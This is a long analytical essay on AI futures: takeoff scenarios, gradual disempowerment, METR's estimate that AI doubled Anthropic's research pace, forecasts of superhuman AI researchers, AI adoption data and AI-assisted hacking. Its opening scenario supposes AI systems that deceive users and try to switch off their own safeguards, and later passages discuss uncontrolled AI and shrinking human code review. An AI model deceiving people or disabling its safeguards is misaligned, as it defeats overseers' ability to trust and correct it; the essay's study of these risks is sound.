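In Hobbhahn's scenario, safety methods work well enough to make AI very useful but not well enough for superintelligence. AI systems regularly deceive their users or try to switch off their own safeguards. Some of these failures cost money and a few cost lives, but none is bad enough to make anyone stop, because the benefits are still larger. At least three developers are within six months of each other. Over the next six months to three years, AI goes from transforming the economy to superintelligence, and five dangers grow at the same time:

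- a war between states over AI, or over the fear of falling behind
- an attack in which a state or a group uses AI to cause mass deaths
- a company too powerful for any government to control
- a country too powerful for any other to resist
- AI that nobody controls

Everyone acts reasonably given the pressure they are under and blames someone else for the race. Eventually one of the dangers causes an irreversible catastrophe, but nobody can predict which one.

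Some invented numbers show why it matters that the dangers all grow at once. If each of the five has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the total risk is about 10%. If each chance rises to 10%, the total is about 41%, although each danger is still unlikely on its own. The total would be lower if the dangers tended to occur together, and could be as low as 10% if they always did. Since international tension would make most of them worse, the total is probably between 10% and 41%.

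This scenario depends more on bad luck during a short, tense period than on a slow loss of influence. It also requires quite fast progress, though much slower than in a full intelligence explosion. If the same changes took thirty years, governments could deal with one or two dangers at a time, as they did with nuclear weapons, and the world might well muddle through.

### The case against a grand plan

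In a comment on Raemon's essay, a reader defended muddling through as a policy. The reader gave the example of someone who saw one of the first industrial steam engines in 1712 and wanted to make sure the technology turned out well. This person might have foreseen steam-powered mills, ships and trains, but not nuclear weapons, the internet or Twitter's effect on a democracy that did not exist yet. Any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and the more of it anyone imposed by force, the more harm it would probably have done. The reader especially fears a plan that requires central control, because the people who would hold it today seem cruel and unwise.

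Raemon largely agreed, and mentioned communism as one attempt to reason ahead that went badly. Raemon also conceded that people might muddle their way to permanent safeguards, and admitted having no plan that avoided muddling entirely. But someone who saw the first steam train and did not expect everything to change would also have been badly wrong. A rough idea of the danger is enough to rule out some actions.

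The steam engine is a good argument for modest plans, but weak evidence about how likely muddling through is. The reader explicitly did not claim that muddling through would probably end well, and supported it only for lack of an alternative. The two cases also differ in a way that matters to Kulveit and colleagues. The factories of the Industrial Revolution needed workers, who could strike and eventually won the vote, while factories run by AI might not need any workers.

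### Would a backlash help?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that all the feedback loops in the gradual scenarios make matters worse. He thinks the scenarios leave out how people would respond. The public mostly looks on, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would deal with any revolt. Jedlička finds such passivity implausible. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The direct effects were mostly short-lived, but many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's screenwriters have already gone on strike partly to get rules on AI.

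People may also react before AI has affected them much. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of superintelligence could similarly cause an upheaval that changes how AI develops. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has strong protection for workers and may cope better with job losses, while China's government can restrict both AI and what people read about it. He therefore thinks humans are more likely to lose influence unevenly across countries than everywhere at once. But countries also compete with each other. In a story that a reader posted under Hobbhahn's essay, a country bans automation after mass unemployment. The jobs do not come back, because countries that still automate outbid it for raw materials and take over its export markets, and its research companies leave. The story is invented,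 but the arithmetic of growth rates applies to countries as well as firms. A country could sustain a ban for decades if it lowered growth by 2 points a year, but not if it lowered growth by 20.

Jedlička does not claim that a backlash would make the world stable. It might halt AI, start a revolution or provoke a counter-revolution. A government might crush it and entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. He warns that societies escaped earlier technological traps partly by luck, and that we would not be here to discuss any trap they had failed to escape.

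According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegation stays reversible as long as people keep the right to decide, can replace the system, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how these safeguards could disappear. Human deliberation looks slow, so officials delegate more to AI. They then get less practice at making decisions, which makes deliberation look even worse, until nobody can challenge the AI. People could still vote, but their votes would no longer change much. Davidson is more hopeful, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of better AI.

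Both views could be right, but about different periods. While employers still need most workers and governments still need their taxes, a backlash can put real pressure on them. It would probably lead to strikes, restrictions, compromises and later revisions, which is what muddling through consists of. If the anger came only after AI had taken over most work, administration and policing, people would have few peaceful ways to act on it. A strike by workers nobody needed would cost their employer nothing, and a failed revolt could leave people with even less control than before.

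## The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

How much time people have to react to AI depends largely on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Until autumn 2026, most of the public evidence came from AI companies' reports about their own work. Anthropic reported in June that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it conceded that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Experts disagree about what such figures mean. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who think fully automated AI research is on the way and others who see AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already used.

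### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Better evidence arrived in November from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026 it had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed the team its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not give the team unrestricted access to its systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, but used free tokens from Anthropic to analyse the data.

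METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and usually a checkable answer. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR also guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. People were still in charge of the research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

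Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the reasons for the 80% figure. Publishing this material might not settle the question, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

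METR's independence is also open to question. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

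But Anthropic had not exaggerated its speed in public. In August it published a document saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

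The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. The company counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress once capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

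### How much depends on the method

The main public evidence for the doubling is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate changes a good deal depending on which models and methods are used.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| An earlier estimate, without Anthropic's newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
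| The same data under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

An acceleration of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one year, whereas an acceleration of 1.1 would need almost no explanation. Including unreleased models makes a visible difference, since someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

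The 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. There is also reason to doubt that Anthropic has doubled its pace while its competitors kept to their old pace. If it had done so for a year, it should be about a year of ordinary progress ahead, but its best public model is roughly level with OpenAI's. Either OpenAI has accelerated too, Anthropic has much stronger unreleased models, or the true acceleration is less than a doubling.

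A change in training methods could also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Companies can switch to reasoning models only once. However, METR's baseline runs until October 2025, so it already includes about a year of these models. Their arrival alone can't explain a further acceleration after that date, although companies may have kept getting better at training them.

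The AECI result is decent evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right, so further improvement hardly shows. The case that AI caused the speedup is weaker still, because it depends on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can examine.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

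Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic's researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast.

1. **Progress comes from algorithms and chips.** Researchers improve algorithms, but a model's capability also depends on the computing power used to train it. If growth in training compute stays the same, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the necessary factor at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
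2. **Better algorithms require labour and experiments.** Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model. Progress in algorithms is then proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human staff still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary factor may be about ten.

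Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

For example, if algorithms and chips each provide half of normal progress, the first step finds that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, or three times as much. The second step squares that 3 to get 9. But squaring also magnifies any error in METR's estimate, as the next table shows. The table assumes the same equal shares and leaves out the third step.

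| Overall pace | Necessary speed-up in algorithms | Necessary speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress therefore becomes a range of about 3 to 25 for labour. Cotra accepts that the true figure could be well above or below ten.

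The assumption that labour and experiments matter equally is also a guess. If labour accounted for two thirds of progress in algorithms, a threefold speed-up would require only about 5 times as much labour; if it accounted for one third, 27 times as much. If Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result were right, and extra thinking could hardly replace experiments, no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace by itself. So if METR is right about AI's role, the shortage of chips has limited progress less than that result implied. Alternatively, Anthropic may have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments.

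Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These reports add little, because a rough calculation and a rough survey can agree by chance. People who estimate their own speed may also count work they would not have bothered to do without AI, as METR (2026) explained in connection with a survey of AI users. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) complained that the company's staff survey was small and poorly framed, and provided little evidence about the level of risk.

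### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Drawing on METR's report, the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

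The group first estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, its effect is a speedup of between 1.7 and 1.8 times, depending on how the gain is divided, and the group used 1.7. This is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The group then used several methods to project when a superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
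| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research productivity from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
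| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can produce an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods behind them use figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic's scores or surveys exaggerate the gain, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The automation figures come from Anthropic's own classification of its research. According to Patel, the company reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. How much this rise matters depends on what counts as leading.

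The last method has a different problem because it discards nearly all of the model's runs and relies on the few that remain. The group had used the same model for its previous forecast, less than three months earlier. Even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The remaining runs may match November for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the projected date became later, because the two figures together imply slower growth in AI's effect than in most of the runs that matched November alone.

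The model may have been wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. Suppose someone fully trusted the model's 4% and thought METR's report was five times more likely if the acceleration had really reached 1.7 than if it hadn't. That person should now think there is only about a 17% chance that it did. Few people should trust the model that much, and its makers didn't. They looked for mistakes in it and reached no strong conclusion. Other experts had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's surprising result is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but also a reason to want a second measurement before relying on a date as precise as February 2027.

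### Two papers that experts rejected

The best evidence on the other side comes from CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks. In its first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded, though a human had to intervene once because it had lost track of where it had put some credentials.

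AI research proved harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the 1-to-6 scale that AI conferences use. The agents' two papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

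The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents even proposed ideas similar to those the human authors had started with.

The agents failed at deciding what to do with these ideas. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them within hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

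Some AI-written papers have done better. In 2025 a leading conference on language research accepted a paper produced by a system called Zochi, though people helped to prepare the manuscript. But peer review is erratic. When a major AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those that are accepted.

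The CRUX test has limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues state. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Two of the project's leaders, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress, but they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews. They also repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. The age of the models is a bigger problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger ones since, and six months is a long gap if AI progress is now twice as fast.

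The rejections do not contradict METR's finding, because METR measured what people achieve with AI's help, while CRUX tested what AI achieves alone. METR also found that AI was not yet making the most important contributions by itself. But the rejections do raise a question about Cotra's calculation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appeals to Amdahl's law, the general rule behind the earlier example of drug discovery and clinical trials. A researcher's work can become ten times as fast only if the parts that AI does not speed up took less than a tenth of the researcher's time. So if Cotra is right about the tenfold speed-up, either open-ended judgement takes up very little of the working day at Anthropic, or AI helps people with it despite doing it badly alone.

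### What mathematics suggests

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer or a simple test can check, and its performance on open-ended ones. The gap is clear. Even in March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the best public models succeeded about half the time on easily checked software projects that would take a person between a month and several years. Yet in November, none of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because that would take the same test on several generations of models, and the CRUX team has tested open-ended AI research only once.

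Mathematics is the extreme case of verifiable work. Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an OpenAI system had solved another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. When AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, it was answering a question that Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859.

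Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do any of those things. He also thinks that the missing abilities matter less in AI research. A new concept may be worth more to mathematicians than a hundred proofs because they want to understand, whereas AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model and will use one that nobody understands. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its main ingredient, attention, before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks that somebody could have invented the full design two years earlier. A system that kept combining known ideas might have found it then.

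This is a strong reply to the claim that AI needs profound originality before it can speed up AI research. It is less convincing about how easily AI can check its ideas. A computer can settle whether a proof in Lean is correct by checking each step. But a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works, because a good result in a small model does not always carry over. An AI mathematician can also make a million bad guesses with little harm, while an AI researcher with a limited number of chips has to choose which guesses to test. The agents in the CRUX test were bad at making that choice. The transformer example also benefits from hindsight, because many other combinations of ideas must have looked equally promising in 2015.

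How much this matters depends on what kind of work leading companies do. Progress in making a model cheaper to run is easy to measure, and agents already help with it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress on such narrow tasks but do not think it will lead to an explosion. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development is open-ended. The proofs are therefore good evidence that AI will soon be excellent at the measurable part of AI research, but we can't infer much from them about how large that part is.

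### A one-time gain or a compounding one

A doubled pace could lead to very different futures. If AI has already sped up everything it can and people remain the bottleneck for the rest, the gain happens only once. If better models keep making researchers faster, the gain compounds, which is why Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The gain could also fade as ideas get harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

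Repeating METR's measurement in late 2027 would help distinguish these cases. Suppose Anthropic was moving at exactly twice its old pace at the start of December 2026. The table shows its progress after that, measured in years at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | Progress after 6 months | Progress after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| It falls steadily back to the old rate within a year | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
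| It stays at twice the old rate | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| It doubles again over the year | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| It doubles every six months | 1.4 | 4.3 |

After six months the four cases are still so close that benchmark scores probably couldn't distinguish them. Even after a year, a constant pace would be hard to tell from one that had doubled again, because METR's interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Only the fastest case would be unmistakable. The measurements may also get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

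A better test would measure the speed-up directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Earlier trials compared working with AI to working without it, and METR (2026) found that they left out many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Giving every participant an AI model should reduce that problem.

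If METR repeated the test with each new model, and each was again nearly twice as useful as the last, the gains would be compounding, at least for this kind of task. If the improvement shrank to 10% per model, it would look more like a one-time gain, provided that the script could still be made much faster. METR would need to test several tasks to be sure, because there is a limit to how fast any one program can run.

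It would also help to know whether other companies are accelerating. If AI causes most of the gain at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing a similar gain, because its researchers also use AI heavily. Patel reports that the tenth who use it most went from using about $1,000 worth of AI coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. An assessment of OpenAI like METR's could show whether this use speeds up progress. It would be more useful if OpenAI allowed METR to publish how much its experiment compute had grown, since without that figure nobody can separate the effect of AI's labour from the effect of more chips.

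Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers. If experts began to accept the agents' work, the main bottleneck found in the first test would be easing, and the case for compounding would be much stronger. If experts kept rejecting it while progress at the companies continued to speed up, that would show that open-ended judgement matters less for AI research than Kapoor and Narayanan believe.

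## The evidence on how fast society adopts AI and repairs its harms

The world can keep muddling through only if people repair harm about as quickly as new harm appears. How much appears depends on what AI can do and how widely people use it. So far AI's abilities have grown fastest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

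Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies this combination of fast progress and a mostly unchanged economy. But Todd, who thought in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, expected it too, so it barely helps decide between the two sides. Data from inside companies are more useful for that.

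### Ten months to double the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer grew by a factor of 2.31.

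AI may not have caused the whole increase. He et al. compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same months, and could attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and could reflect better AI tools that all developers shared or something unrelated. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

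The order to double output had little effect by itself. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. This resembles the slow learning that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, except that it took ten months instead of decades. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

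The shift in code review matters more for human control. The company's developers proposed 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The company closed the gap mostly by having AI review changes. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on only 21% of changes, down from 39%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss faults that build up slowly.

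The argument for muddling through usually expects human bottlenecks to slow AI. This one eased within months, because the company needed people less once it accepted an AI's approval. There are signs of the same change at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined about 2,100 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. At least 17% of the latest changes showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. Among the contributors whose work showed the most automation, the rate of human review had fallen from about half to less than 30%. The decline was concentrated in this group. For other AI-written changes, the gap in review rates disappeared once the study gave each contributor equal weight.

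### Far more code, a little more software

A company can double its code changes without doubling its output of useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

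| What Demirer and colleagues measured | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases, or finished versions | 1.3 |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work, which is low and means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

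A simplified version of their model shows how little extra code raises output when human work doesn't keep up. Suppose a finished product needs code C and human work H in equal measure. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If H stays at 1 and the amount of code doubles from 1 to 2, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by about 26%. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, after which output can rise much further only if human work speeds up.

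The limit disappears if AI takes over the human work too, as it did with much of the reviewing at the company that He and colleagues studied. The 0.25 figure is therefore good evidence about the tools of 2022 to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company trusts AI to test and release software.

Customers may be the next bottleneck. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and slightly in Google's Play Store. But Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The share of new apps that failed to find a modest audience also rose, which suggests that many of the extra apps were not worth much. Flat total use alone would not show this, because people have limited time and total use could stay flat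 even if the apps got better. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have helped more.

### Revenue, jobs and prescriptions

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people expected. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. Forecasters with excellent records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. In September, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of about $65 billion, while *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company at that point.

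But spending on AI can grow much faster than the work people do with it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending per developer on the main AI coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while code changes increased about 1.7-fold. AI use across the whole economy is also still modest. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected. Programming is far ahead of other work. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that found AI had helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

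American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, because many people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). AI seems to have caused little of this. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost the most jobs, 31,000, while investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

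Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with well over 150 million workers. Goldman also estimated that data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the earlier trend. The unemployment rate could miss some damage, since it excludes people who lost jobs to AI and stopped looking for work, but a large effect would probably be visible by now.

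Medicine is an example of AI adoption where the law requires permission. In October 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients from a short list of creams and gels. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions in advance and reviews the next 400 afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The limits depend on the number of patients rather than on time, so if the AI wrote 20 prescriptions a day, it would reach the last stage in 25 days.

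| Figure | What it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 180% more coding activity but 30% more releases | Slow diffusion | Human work after the coding stage limited the gain |
| No increase in total use of new apps | Slow diffusion | More supply did not change what people do |
| $100 billion in annual revenue by July 2026 | Fast diffusion | Customers bought AI sooner than forecasters expected |
| AI help with a third of new American software functions by the end of 2024 | Fast diffusion | The first popular AI coding assistant had come out only in June 2022 |
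| Twice as many code changes after ten months | Both | Learning took time, but much less than for electricity |
| Unemployment of 4.0% | Both | AI may change jobs slowly, or may only just have become good enough to replace people |
| Utah's trial of AI prescribing | Both | The AI may treat only one mild condition, but doctors soon stop checking every case |

The figures support the claim that organisations change more slowly than AI does, but they give little support to the claim that adoption will take decades. The best evidence for slow adoption comes from software, where a stage that people control limits output, but companies have already begun to hand such stages to AI.

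### From danger to response in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. They had about two months to do this before the public could use a model of the same class. Anthropic launched that model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

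Glasswing could not protect an organisation that was slow to install the repairs, and the head start was temporary. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Barry estimated, they would match the April model in about October or November.

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October and let anyone download it from 4 November. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, which could annoy an attacker but would not stop one who can try again. This repair was also early, but it was too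 weak, and Moonshot cannot recall the downloaded copies.

Attacks had already begun to increase. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is at least a sevenfold rise in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

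Public warnings took two to three months. The British agency said that the attacks were not new in kind and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is reassuring, because nobody has to invent a repair. But thousands of separate organisations have to act on the warnings, and organisations often don't follow good practice they have known about for many years.

The fastest reactions came in cryptography. Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American digital signature standard. Anthropic published the attack in late July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The repair was nearly perfect, but it was also easy because nobody was using HAWK yet.

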